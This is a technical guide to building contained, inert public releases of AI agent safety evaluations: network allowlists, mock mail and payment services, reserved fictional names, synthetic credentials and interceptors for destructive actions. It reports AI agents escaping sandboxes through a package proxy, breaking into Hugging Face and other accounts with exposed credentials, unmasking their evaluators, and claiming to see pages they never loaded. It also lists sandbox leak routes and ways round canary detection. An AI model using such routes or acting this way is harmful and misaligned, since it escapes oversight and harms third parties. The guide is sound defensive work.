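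The broker then has the outside connection, so it needs limits too. UK AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect's own code. In Hawk, the broker has open internet access, partly because it installs software packages. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company restricts its harness more tightly, with a firewall that blocks outbound traffic by default. The harness can reach only required destinations, such as the model's API, through proxies that inspect and log the traffic. This is a better pattern for a release because the firewall would stop a carelessly written email tool in the harness from reaching a mail server.

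Some agents, including many command-line coding assistants, run entirely inside the sandbox and must contact the model from there. Adding the model API's host to the allowlist makes this possible, but it can permit too much. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, its product for non-programmers, which needed to reach Anthropic's API. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's account, because the same API also stores files. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist.

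Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carried the session's own access token. An evaluation can restrict access further with a small relay on the internal network that forwards requests to generate text and refuses all other API requests, including those for file storage.

The relay or broker also has to refuse tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as the web search and code execution that several providers offer during a model call. The sandbox's network rules don't affect these tools, because the traffic starts in the provider's data centre. An agent in a container with no network can still reach websites if the harness has enabled web search. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Hawk can reject requests to use these tools at its strict level, along with requests for the provider to fetch an image or file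 from a web address.

### Installing software without the internet

Agents often need software that the sandbox lacks, so authors give it internet access. UK AISI did so for this reason in the July test. The simplest alternative is to install everything while building the image, the saved file system from which each sandbox starts. The build needs the internet, but the agent isn't running yet. The author should publish the finished image with its checksum, a short code computed from the contents, so that users can confirm they have the same image. If the release contained only build instructions, each user would download the packages again, and some might have changed.

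An image works when the author can predict which tools the agent will need, which UK AISI points out is difficult for complex tasks. A frozen local mirror allows more freedom. It is a copy of part of a package registry, made on a fixed date and placed on the internal network, and the agent can install any package it contains. All of PyPI would take up many terabytes, so the author has to choose a subset. Some runs will fail because a package is missing, but this is usually tolerable in a safety evaluation.

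The package mirror should have no outside connection. A proxy that fetches missing packages from the real registry looks much the same to the agent and is more convenient, but it needs a route to the internet. OpenAI's models escaped through a package proxy. A frozen mirror may have flaws too, but an agent that takes it over is still on an internal network with no internet access.

### Internet access as an exception

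After its incident, UK AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in cyber tests, and someone must now justify granting it. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it began building them into its cyber ranges too. It also promised monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. On 1 October 2026, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the security changes it had made to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

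US agencies gave similar advice two weeks later. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises voluntary practices that the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The agencies recommend strict network allowlists, with permitted traffic routed through a monitored gateway. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

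These policies can still allow internet access, which some tests may need to measure what they are meant to measure. When one of Anthropic's partners needs it, the company works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. A public release can't rely on case-by-case review, because nobody will be there to discuss an exception with the user, so the author has to justify the exception in advance in the entry's purpose field. If the author can't narrow a test's internet access to named hosts, the test probably shouldn't be in a release described as inert.

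### Routes that a block can miss

Even a short allowlist leaves a way to send data out, because a GET request can carry data in the URL. A sandbox may also contain more real information than its author realises. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox, despite initial countermeasures. The agent also inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Even an evaluation built entirely on fictional data could leak this kind of information about its user to any host on the allowlist.

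Authors also tend to think of outbound traffic as web traffic and forget other routes, such as name lookups. A name server that has no record of a name usually forwards the query to outside servers, so the name leaves the environment even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. A sandbox with no network should have no name server either. On an internal network, the name server should answer only for machines in the test and not forward other queries.

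IPv6, the newer system of numeric addresses, can also let traffic out. Many firewalls keep separate rules for IPv6 and the older IPv4, so a computer with both can pass every IPv4 check while its IPv6 connection stays open. Switching IPv6 off is easiest unless the test needs it. Hawk's proxy looks up only IPv4 addresses and returns an error for a site that has only an IPv6 address.

The cloud metadata service is the most dangerous thing to leave unblocked when an evaluation runs on a rented server. The cloud provider runs this service at a fixed internal address to give each machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the customer's account. Requests to it don't have to cross the internet, so blocking internet access may leave it reachable. Hawk blocks these addresses for every sandbox on its Kubernetes system, regardless of the task's own settings, but not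 when a user runs the test locally with Docker.

Traffic to the user's own network should also be blocked. Docker's sandbox product blocks the standard private address ranges by default, which covers most home and office networks. Its documentation shows how to block four of these ranges explicitly, but the usual metadata address lies outside all four, so copying only those lines into another firewall would leave that address reachable. A preflight check should therefore try each of these routes separately, because a failed attempt to load a web page doesn't show that the other routes are blocked.

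## Mock recipients and fictional targets

If an agent tries to email a stolen customer list from a sandbox with no outbound network, it gets a connection error. This protects the customers, but the tester learns little about what the agent would have sent, so the test needs a mock recipient. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that an agent under test will actually send the emails its instructions call for. It advises testers to use mock or sandboxed versions of outside services unless a valid result depends on the real ones.

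### How a mock captures a message

To send the customer list to a competitor, the agent calls an email tool with a recipient, subject, text and attachment. The tool connects to a mail server on the internal network, which stores the message and reports success. The server cannot relay mail to other servers, so the message goes no further, but the agent continues as if it had been sent. After the run, the grader reads the stored message and checks who would have received what.

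Mailpit, a free program for developers testing their own mail features, works this way. According to MacPorts, a catalogue of Mac software, it stores messages in memory or on disk instead of delivering them, and scripts can read them through an interface. Mailpit also has an optional relay and an optional webhook, which sends a notice to a chosen web address whenever a message arrives. Both should stay off, and the server should hold no login for a real mail service, so that switching on the relay by accident would have little effect.

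By default, Mailpit keeps only the latest 500 messages. It can receive 100 to 200 a second, so an agent that leaked the customer list and then sent 500 harmless notes could push the evidence out of the store in about five seconds. The evaluation's author should raise the limit and have the grader reject any run that reaches it.

The mock mail server should accept mail for any address, including ones the scenario's author did not anticipate. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes tests in which agents guessed an employee's address instead of looking it up. The correct address ended in angsanacapital.com, but agents wrote to angsana.com six times and to two other wrong domains once each. A live mail server could have delivered internal company mail to whoever owns those domains. A mock that rejected unknown recipients would also have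 prevented this, but the grader would never have seen the misdirected message, because mail servers reject a recipient before they receive the text. If a scenario needs a bounce, the mock can store the message and then send a failure notice.

A stored message can also expose a false claim. In one run that Baek and colleagues reviewed, an agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, but it had attached nothing. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business web applications, includes checks that messages were sent to the correct recipients with the right content. Recipient checks should also cover blind copies, whose addresses appear in the delivery instructions but not in the visible header. Reviewers should read captured mail as plain text, because a formatted message can link to an outside image that an ordinary browser will fetch.

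### Payments, code, packages and emergency calls

The same pattern works for other services. A mock payment service records the payee and the amount, returns a transaction number and has no connection to a bank. Payment companies offer test modes, but these run on outside servers, and replacing the test key with a live one can turn a test payment into a real one.

Code hosting is harder to fake because agents use so many of its functions, so authors often install a real program, such as GitLab, on the internal network. GitLab can send notification emails, copy projects to other servers and call outside addresses when code changes. The author should turn these features off or point them at other mocks, and the internal network should block outside connections from any feature the author misses.

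A mock package registry has to accept the agent's uploads and serve packages to the fictional company's machines, which should install them only from this registry. An agent that attempts an attack like the one Claude Mythos 5 carried out through PyPI then gets a realistic result without reaching a real computer.

Emergency and reporting lines need extra care because an agent may contact them when nobody expected it to. An agent that finds fraud in a fictional company's accounts might write to a real regulator whose address it learned in training. A false report wastes investigators' time, and a false emergency call could send police to someone's home. An evaluation's author can't list in advance every address an agent might use, which is another reason for the mail server to accept mail to any address. A mock telephone tool should record the number and the agent's words, answer with a scripted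 operator and contain no code that can place a real call.

### Four ways to build a mock

| Design | Realism | Repeatability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies: the tool always returns the same prepared text | Low, because a sent message never shows up in the "sent" folder | Exact | Only the calls that the author foresaw |
| Stateful fake: a small program updates its own data and answers from it | Good through tools, weaker if the agent has to use a screen | Exact, from the same starting data | The functions that the author wrote |
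| Real application, hosted locally | High | Good after a full reset | Nearly everything the software does, including features the author forgot |
| Results written by another model | Uneven, because the model may contradict itself | Poor | Almost any call |

Fixed replies are enough when the test result depends on a single action, such as whether the agent sends the email, but they fail once the agent checks its own work.

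*EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office email tasks, uses a stateful fake instead of a live mail provider. Its mailboxes run in memory over a frozen set of messages. Its developers regraded all 1,648 saved results offline and got the same scores, so the grading is repeatable, although a model's behaviour will still vary between runs. The saved results do not record the exact version of the code and tool definitions, so a later user can't be sure of running the same test.

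*VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that combine several data tools, partly solves this problem. It ships with a checksum of the tools' names and input formats, and a run stops with an error before the first query if the user's copy differs. But the checksum does not cover the code behind the tools, so it would not detect an email tool that someone had connected to a live server. A release should also include a checksum of that code.

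Some projects combine mock services with self-hosted ones. *MobileWorld* (2025), which tests agents on phone apps, kept a mail app's screens but replaced its server with a small file-based mock. For team chat, its developers hosted Mattermost, an open-source program.

In the last design, the harness passes each tool call to a second model, which writes a plausible result. Baek and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2023, as an example of testing in emulated high-stakes situations. This design is the safest for outsiders because no real tool runs. It can also handle calls that nobody foresaw. But the second model may return a file that the agent deleted ten steps earlier, or give the file different contents in the next run. The design is useful for exploring a risk with little work before building a proper environment.

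For a public release, a stateful fake is usually the best choice. It runs on a laptop, and it can't relay a message if nobody has written the code to do so. Real software is worth the extra work when the risk depends on details that a fake would leave out, such as GitLab's permission settings.

### Real applications in OpenAgentSafety

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with real software. The agent has a command line, a browser, a file system, a Python interpreter and a chat tool. The benchmark hosts its own copies of GitLab, the file-sharing program OwnCloud and the task tracker Plane. The team wrote 80 tasks by hand and used a model to produce variations, for a total of 356. In one task, a simulated sales director tries to persuade the agent to delete two departments' budget lines without clearance.

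After each run, a script checks the files, databases and websites for harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. The script misses harmful attempts that fail. For GPT-4o, the scripts detected harm in 33% of the tasks in which the agent reached the risky point, while a model given the full record classified 66% as unsafe. A mock that logs refused and incomplete requests would give the scripts evidence of some failed attempts.

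This realism reduced the benchmark's coverage. Between 35% and 49% of tasks, depending on the model, ended before the agent reached the risk, typically because it failed to log in, navigate a website or use a tool correctly. The main result, that models acted unsafely in 49% to 73% of tasks, excludes these runs. Over all tasks, the range is 30% to 41%. The judging model probably overcounted the early failures. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, it labelled 42% as failures, while human reviewers counted only 21%. Newer agents should also fail early less often than the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. Evaluation authors should still report how many runs reached the risk, because otherwise an incapable agent will look safe.

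Testing one model took 24 to 30 hours on three cloud servers with 300 GB of storage each, which would be hard to manage on a laptop. Vijayvargiya and colleagues could reset the whole system within minutes. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which uses some of the same applications, restores its exact starting state in seconds. Its containers share a network on which short names such as "crm" and "chat" resolve to the right application. Containers on an ordinary shared Docker network can also reach the internet, so an author who copies this setup should mark the network as internal.

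### Simulated users and live services in the Singapore and Korea tests

Baek and colleagues report a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes of whether agents leak data during routine work, with no attacker. In one scenario, the agent has to send meeting notes to another company without revealing that its own side is considering suing that company. The institutes designed 12 scenarios and built separate environments. Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on every scenario, for 720 runs in total.

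Most of the tools were mocks or locally hosted applications, but some were live. The testers found Slack, a commercial team-chat service, hard to reproduce, so they connected agents to a real workspace where users could see the messages. In a flight-booking run, an agent claimed to see confirmation pages it had never loaded, then created two real Google Calendar events for the unconfirmed booking. An institute can supervise its own accounts, but in a public release each user would have to connect an account, and some would connect one they share with colleagues. Replacing Slack with Mattermost would make the test less realistic but keep the messages inside it.

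On the six scenarios that Singapore had written, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment but only 35% in Korea's. The mocks may not explain the whole gap, because each institute also built its own agent software and connected the simulated user differently. But if a release only describes its mock services and leaves users to build them, their results will probably be hard to compare.

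A fourth model played the human user, and it sometimes made up facts. When an agent reported that it couldn't find a booking confirmation, the simulated user invented a reservation number, flight times and a price, and the run continued with those details. The testers reduced these inventions by giving the simulated user more facts about the scenario and telling it to stay within them. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began acting as the assistant. These runs generally recovered after a few turns, with no apparent effect on the scores.

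The most serious problem for a safety evaluation is a simulated user that grants a permission the author never intended, because an agent that relies on that permission has not clearly exceeded its scope. The harness should save every simulated reply so that reviewers can exclude such runs.

### Why one name search is not enough

A plausible name for a fictional company may already belong to somebody. Irregular normally runs a background check on such names, but its check missed a real domain because it was not widely known, and several developers' models later attacked it. In another run, a model went to a site with only a somewhat similar name and found credentials there.

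After an evaluation is released, an unsuspecting business may register a domain that the evaluation uses as a fictional target. Someone who has read the release could also register it to collect whatever agents send there or to feed them instructions. If the evaluation uses an unclaimed package name, the agent itself can register that name on a public registry.

Invented personal details can also match those of real people. In the Singapore and Korea refund scenario, the fictional customer had a Gmail address and gave a telephone number with a New York area code. Either might be in use, and a search of public records might not reveal that.

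### Names and numbers reserved for tests

In 1999 the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, reserved four domain name endings: .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost. One reason was that test code might get out of its testbed and run on the real internet. *Special-Use Domain Names* (Cheshire and Krochmal, 2013) specifies how software should treat these names. Later standards similarly reserve addresses, and telephone authorities reserve phone numbers.

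| Reserved item | How it behaves | Use in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Names ending in .test | Nobody can register them, but a private name server may answer for them | Mock services that the agent contacts |
| Names ending in .invalid | Lookups should always fail | Addresses that must never work |
| Names ending in .localhost | They lead back to the machine making the request | Best avoided |
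| example.com, example.net, example.org | They resolve normally on the public internet | Text that the agent only reads |
| IPv4 blocks 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24 | They should not appear on the public internet | Fictional logs and documents |
| IPv6 blocks 2001:db8::/32 and 3fff::/20 | They must not carry actual traffic | Fictional logs and documents |
| North American numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 | They do not work | Fictional contacts |
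| UK numbers such as 020 7946 0000 to 0999 (London) and 07700 900000 to 900999 (mobile) | The regulator keeps them for drama | Fictional contacts |

Example.com has a working website, so a request to it will leave the test environment if the network is open. A .localhost name is risky in a tool that runs outside the sandbox, as Inspect's tools do, because it resolves to the user's own computer. A .test name can also be unsafe. Name servers should reject it by default, but Cheshire and Krochmal warn that results are likely to differ between networks, and some companies use .test for internal development machines. If the evaluation's own name server fails to start, a lookup could return the address of one of those machines.

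Running mocks can't use the IP addresses reserved for documentation. *RFC 5737* (Arkko, 2010) states that the IPv4 blocks are not for local use, and *Expanding the IPv6 Documentation Space* (Huston and Buraglio) prohibits actual traffic on the IPv6 ones. Mocks need private addresses instead, which the user's office may also be using. A fictional database server could have the same address as a real printer, so the mocks' internal network must have no connection to the office network.

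NANPA's *555 Line Numbers*, from the administrator of North American numbering, reserves only a hundred 555 telephone numbers for fiction, though many people think all of them are fictional. It lists 555-1212 as a working directory service. Ofcom's *Numbers for drama* offers British authors a thousand numbers in each range, but the regulator has ruled out allocating the area-code ranges only for the foreseeable future, not permanently.

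A reserved name also protects people only if software treats it as reserved. *Microsoft mishandling example.com*, a post on the website TinyApps, reports that when a dummy account at example.com was set up in Outlook, the program filled in the mail servers of Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese company, and could have sent them a test password. The domain's public records correctly indicated that it accepted no mail, but an entry in Microsoft's database had been wrong since February 2020. TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally fixed a bizarre issue that saw it reroute traffic* reports that Microsoft has corrected the entry. An outbound block would have stopped the login despite the database error.

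### Realistic names under the publisher's control

Reserved names look artificial, which can affect the results. In the flight-booking scenario, some agents behaved differently after deciding that the website was a demo.

A publisher can instead register realistic domains, so that if containment fails, traffic to them goes to the publisher and not to a stranger. The publisher should run no services on these domains and add a DNS record, as example.com has, showing that they accept no mail. Otherwise, the publisher could collect users' leaked data. The main drawback is that the publisher has to keep renewing the domains while copies of the release circulate, which may be for years. A lapsed domain is more dangerous than a random unregistered one because old copies still send agents to it. A publisher who can't commit to renewing the domains should use .test.

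A private name server lets the author use any domain name for free. It runs on the internal network, returns a mock's address for each fictional name and reports that all other names do not exist. For encrypted websites, the author also has to create certificates that the sandbox accepts. *MobileWorld*'s developers had to modify an app for the social network Mastodon because the app required encrypted connections, which their local server did not offer.

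A private name server has no effect outside the sandbox. If the harness allows web searches that run on the model provider's servers, the agent may find the real owner of a fictional name, so it is best to own the domains and also have a private name server answer for them during the test.

### Checking names before each run

Irregular now calls for rechecking names before each run, because people constantly register new domains. A workable rule is to start a run only if every fictional name in it is reserved, still belongs to the publisher, or has just passed a check.

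The author should keep all the names in one file, from which the prompts, mailboxes and websites take them. Before the agent starts, a script outside the sandbox can look up each domain in the registration records, since a domain may have an owner but no website. The script should also look for package and account names on the public services an agent might try, and search the web for company names. It should check obvious variants too, such as angsana.com for angsanacapital.com. If the script finds a new match or can't complete a lookup, it should block the run until the user chooses a spare name from the file. The results should record which names the run used.

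This check needs internet access, which some users' test machines won't have. The maintainers could publish a dated result that the script accepts for a few days. If a batch lasts longer than a day, the script should repeat the check daily.

A search that finds no match can't prove that a name is unused, because a small firm may have no website and a private email address may appear in no public record. The author should therefore fill the scenario with domains, email addresses and telephone numbers that are reserved or that the author owns, and rely on searches only for names that nobody can reserve, such as those of companies and people.

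## Synthetic credentials and synthetic data

A mock database or mail server usually requires a password, and many safety tests measure what an agent does with a password it has no permission to use. In Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, which tests how well agents get around a container's restrictions, the agent must find planted credentials in four of the 15 challenges. A planted credential must look worth using without giving access to any real system.

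### From creation to disposal

Suppose an agent is asked only to schedule a meeting, and the test records whether it uses a database key left in an email in a fictional employee's inbox. When the run starts, the harness generates the key with the operating system's secure random generator. The key has the prefix, length and alphabet of a real one, because many programs reject a malformed key before trying it. The harness writes the key into the email and into the mock database's list of accepted keys. If the agent logs in, the database records the time, the key and the request. After the run, the harness saves that log for the grader and deletes the sandbox, including the mock database, which was the only system that accepted the key.

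*SeClaw* (2026), a system that builds security tests for agents, creates a new container for each run and destroys it afterwards. The container holds only the files, tools and environment variables that the task specifies.

Fresh keys also make leaks easier to trace, since a key that turns up in another run or a public log can be matched to the run it came from. Because the release contains only the code that makes keys, later models can't have memorised the values from its published files. The results should list each run's synthetic keys so anyone who finds one in a transcript can confirm it is fake.

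A correctly formatted key can still look planted. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating better decoys, gives the example of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key with a generic user name, which a skilled attacker would recognise as bait because nothing ties it to the organisation. In the inbox test, the email should therefore name the fictional company's server and come from someone who would plausibly have the key.

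### Dead values, test-only values and canaries

A dead value, meaning a credential that no system accepts, is enough when the test ends with the agent taking or sending it, for instance by pasting it into an email. If the agent tries to log in with it, the login fails, and the tester never learns what the agent would have done after logging in.

A test-only value, like the database key above, works only on the mock service. Using one takes more effort because the mock has to check it, but it lets the tester see whether the agent reads one table or copies the whole database.

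A *canary* is a planted value or file whose use or change raises an alarm. Companies leave canary keys, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use, among their working ones. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes a system that creates real AWS keys with a policy denying every action on every resource. A thief who tries such a key gets an error, Amazon logs the failure, and the system finds the key in the log and sends an alert. According to Thinkst Canary's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken*, Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes.

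That alarm depends on a request reaching Amazon, which can't happen in a sandbox with no internet access, so the absence of an alert doesn't show that the key went unused. In an offline test, the harness has to detect use locally by searching tool calls, captured mail, mock-service logs and refused connections for the key. The search should include common encodings such as base64, although an agent that splits the key into pieces could still evade it.

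Some canary keys are also easy to recognise. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how an attacker stole the software company's secrets and set off its canary by running TruffleHog, a program that finds credentials and tests whether they work. But TruffleHog can recognise free canary keys without contacting AWS, and an agent could run the same program.

A public release shouldn't include a canary key that reports over the internet. Every copy would contain the same key, and the first stranger to scan the repository would set it off. Users who want one as a backup alarm for a leaking sandbox can create it for their own runs.

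### The chance of matching a live key

If *N* live keys exist among *M* equally likely values, a random key matches one of them with probability *N*/*M*. Sixteen random characters from an alphabet of 32 give 32^16, or 2^80, possible values, which is about 1.2 × 10^24. With a billion live keys, the chance of a match is roughly 1 in 10^15. Over a million runs with a new key each time, it is about one in a billion. Fixed prefixes don't count towards the 2^80, because every key of that type shares them. A match would do no harm unless the agent sent the key to the service that accepts it.

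This calculation fails when a person or a language model makes up the value. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that when the company asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations, it got only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. At that rate, two people making the same request would both receive that password about 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36).

Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, compared with about 98 for random passwords of the same length. Entropy measures unpredictability, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed. Irregular also searched GitHub for typical fragments of model-written passwords and found dozens of results, including setup instructions. An author who lets a model invent "a realistic password" could therefore publish one that works on a real server.

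Short identity numbers are even riskier to generate at random. US Social Security numbers have nine digits, which allows fewer than a billion values, and the government has issued hundreds of millions of them, so a random one may well belong to somebody.

### Real credentials that get in by accident

Even a well-made synthetic key offers little protection if the user's real keys are in the same sandbox. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can read files anywhere on the computer, including stored API keys and login tokens, unless the user turns on sandboxing. Large companies have this problem too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

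| Route | How a real credential gets in | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The harness copies all the user's settings into the sandbox | Pass only the variables that the task needs |
| Mounted folders | The user shares a home folder to give the agent some project files | Copy the task files in and mount nothing |
| Saved logins | The sandbox uses the user's browser profile or SSH login | Use a new profile and switch off login forwarding |
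| Cloud identity services | A rented server gives temporary credentials to any program that asks | Block the service and give the server no cloud permissions |
| Build files and logs | A key used to download a private package stays in the image or its log | Build on a clean machine from public sources |

Login forwarding is easy to miss because it doesn't put a key in the sandbox. SSH, a standard way to log in to remote machines, can use a helper program that holds the user's private keys and signs login requests. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the company's sandbox product forwards this helper by default, although sandboxes built from its newest type of configuration must request it. Programs in the sandbox can't copy the private key, but they can ask the helper for signatures. If the network rules allow the connection, an agent could log in to a server or change code as the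 user.

Docker's saved service keys are also global by default, so a key stored for another project is available to the evaluation's sandbox. Users should limit each key to a named sandbox.

Build files put the author at risk as well as the user. A Docker image keeps the results of earlier build steps, so anyone who downloads the image can recover a key that was deleted in a later step.

### A scan that refuses to start the run

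Before the agent starts, a script should inspect the finished sandbox and stop the run if it finds a credential that the harness didn't create. Some checks don't require judging whether a string is a secret. The script can compare the environment variables with a short list of expected ones, look for the SSH helper and for folders mounted from the user's machine, and try to reach the cloud identity service. Any unexpected variable stops the run, even if its value is harmless.

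Searching files for strings that look like keys is much less reliable. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) measured the precision of nine tools (the share of their alarms that pointed to real secrets). GitHub's scanner reached 75%, the open-source program Gitleaks 46% and an unnamed commercial tool 25%. Five of the nine were below 7%, and users who keep getting false alarms will switch the scan off. These figures are three years old, and the rate also depends on what a tool searches. *SecretSifter* (2026), which tested a newer detector on one organisation's web traffic, cautions that its false-alarm counts may differ elsewhere.

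An evaluation can avoid most false alarms because the harness has a complete list of the synthetic keys it created. The scanning script can exempt those exact values and treat any other key as suspect. It shouldn't exempt whole folders, because it would then miss a real key stored in one of them. The maintainers can also review every alarm in the published image once and record the harmless ones, so a user's scan only has to examine what differs from that image.

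The script should print a suspect key's location and type but not the key itself, since the log may end up in published results. It should also skip live tests like TruffleHog's, which would use the credential that the scan is meant to keep out of the run. If the scan crashes or can't read a folder, the run should not go ahead. A clean result doesn't prove that there are no real credentials, because the scan can miss a password that is an ordinary word and doesn't look like a key.

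### Keeping the model's API key outside

Almost every run of a hosted model needs one real credential, the user's API key. An agent that obtained it could spend the user's money and call models without the harness recording the calls. Anthropic asks its external cyber evaluators to keep API keys out of the test environment. METR's Hawk rejects any evaluation configuration that contains an API key.

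Command-line coding assistants that run inside the sandbox expect an API key. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* explains how Inspect keeps the real key out of the sandbox. The assistant sends its model requests to a small server inside the sandbox, which relays them to the harness, and the harness calls the model with the real key. Inspect never forwards credentials the assistant sends, so the assistant can use a fake key. The bridge also serves only the models specified for the evaluation. Inspect has another bridge for agents that run in the harness's own process, but it gives them access to the user's network and files. UK AISI warns against using this second bridge with adversarial models, and a public release should avoid it too.

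Docker's product extends the idea to other services. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and a proxy on the user's machine puts the real key into requests to approved sites. The agent can't read the key, but it can still do whatever the key allows on those sites. Hawk's proxy can restrict a credential to named paths on a site, though METR points out that if one of those paths repeats the request's headers in its reply, the agent receives the key. Docker's proxy masks some types of secret in replies, but Docker acknowledges that the proxy can miss a secret that a service has altered, for example by splitting it across several fields.

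### When a real credential is unavoidable

Some tests need real accounts. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers created email, GitHub and Apple Developer accounts for an agent they tested on submitting an iPhone app. Setting up the agent's environment, including those accounts, took about eight hours of work and $50 in API costs.

A test that uses a live credential is not inert, so the release should omit the credential, and users who want to run the live version should create their own. The credential should belong to a separate account that contains nothing else of value, and its permissions should cover only what the task needs, such as reading one repository. The provider should enforce the spending cap, because a cap in the harness may fail along with the harness.

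The credential should also expire quickly. Straiker, an AI security company, describes a design in which each run gets a GitHub token that lasts at most an hour and works for only one approved repository. A broker outside the test environment renews the token only if the controls are healthy and nothing has stopped the run. Containing a run revokes its token immediately. AWS advises replacing test credentials after every assessment and checking the access logs for unauthorised use. It warns that shared or long-lived credentials can end up in logs and reports.

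Before the first run, users should rehearse revocation by revoking a credential, trying to use it and timing how long the provider takes to refuse it. Deleting a stored copy of a credential does not revoke it. Docker's proxy, for example, can fetch a key from a password manager and keeps it for 55 minutes by default. If a user deleted the key from the password manager in an emergency, the agent could still use it for up to 55 minutes.

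### Fictional people

Real personal data often ends up in test systems because realistic records are hard to make. In Help Net Security's *Production data in testing is still common*, Erika Dean, security chief of the software-testing company Tricentis, gives cheque images and Social Security number checks as examples. Both need accurate, distinctive data, so companies have used their customers' records, sometimes in systems with weaker controls. An evaluation's author loses all control over the data in it once the evaluation is public.

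The evaluation's author should generate fictional people from scratch rather than delete the names from real records, since a birth date, postcode and unusual job can together identify someone. A short program can draw names, dates and jobs from lists and keep them consistent, so that an employee's manager exists and a patient's age matches the birth date. Asking a language model for complete biographies is riskier because the model may reproduce details of real people from its training data.

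Personal records can stay the same across runs to keep results comparable, as long as the harness still replaces the keys inside them. Social Security numbers can start with 000 or 666, which the US government does not issue. If software in the test rejects them, the author should change the software's check rather than use numbers that might be real. Some fictional names will match living people, so a record that accuses someone of fraud should use a common name and no real employer or town.

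Researchers from Harvard, MIT and other institutions gave OpenClaw agents simulated personal data inside a virtual machine for *Agents of Chaos*, a security study described in Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*.

### Traces of the person running the test

UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an April experiment in which the institute told an agent, OpenClaw, to learn as much as it could about its deployment. The agent used a username in the container's name-server settings to find an employee's full name. It identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and security certificates, and the institute's cloud provider from hardware identifiers. A single API call returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct the history of the institute's research. A relay that accepts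 only requests to generate text would have blocked that call.

UK AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When the institute hid its internal addresses behind a proxy, the agent connected to services directly and read the institute's name in their certificates. An agent with an ordinary task would have less reason to search this hard, but it could still come across such a name.

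On a laptop, the most likely traces of the user are their name in folder paths, the computer's name, and the name and email address that the version-control program Git attaches to code changes. The release can set all of these to fictional values. Blank values would protect the user equally well, but UK AISI notes that an empty environment can suggest to an agent that it is in a test. The harness should also remove the user's details from error messages before the agent sees them, since messages from tools that run outside the sandbox may include real folder paths.

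### Real credentials on a reachable network

Synthetic credentials can't stop an agent from finding real ones elsewhere. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents that had reached the internet found credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had left exposed, and used some of them. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face itself, OpenAI has counted four accounts on four services that its models entered this way during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. An agent without internet access can also find working credentials if its sandbox can reach an office network where a file server still has its default password.

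## Intercepting destructive actions before they take effect

Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a fictional company's file server. It has no internet access and only synthetic credentials, but it can still delete the company's backups. Deleting fictional backups is harmless, but the agent could do a great deal of harm if the user has shared a real folder with the sandbox. An interceptor checks each action before it takes effect, which protects any real files or services the agent can still reach.

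### What counts as destructive

Agents seem to ruin files by overwriting them at least as often as by deleting them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing (such as replacing a file's contents with placeholder text), 39% deletion and 17% leaking secrets. The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. That share is probably lower for everyday mistakes, since people are more likely to report a serious loss.

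For an evaluation, an action is destructive if the user can't fully reverse it or if it affects someone who hasn't agreed to it. Sending, publishing, paying and changing permissions are therefore destructive, as are deleting and overwriting. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a simpler scheme that sorts tools into read, write and delete, then allows them, denies them or asks the user. Under that scheme, sending an email would presumably count as a write, like saving a draft, so an evaluation needs finer categories.

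Some actions destroy nothing themselves but make later harm easier to cause or harder to detect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent whose default rules also stop the agent from disabling logs or installing a login key that would let it return later. An evaluation's policy should cover both actions.

### From tool call to result

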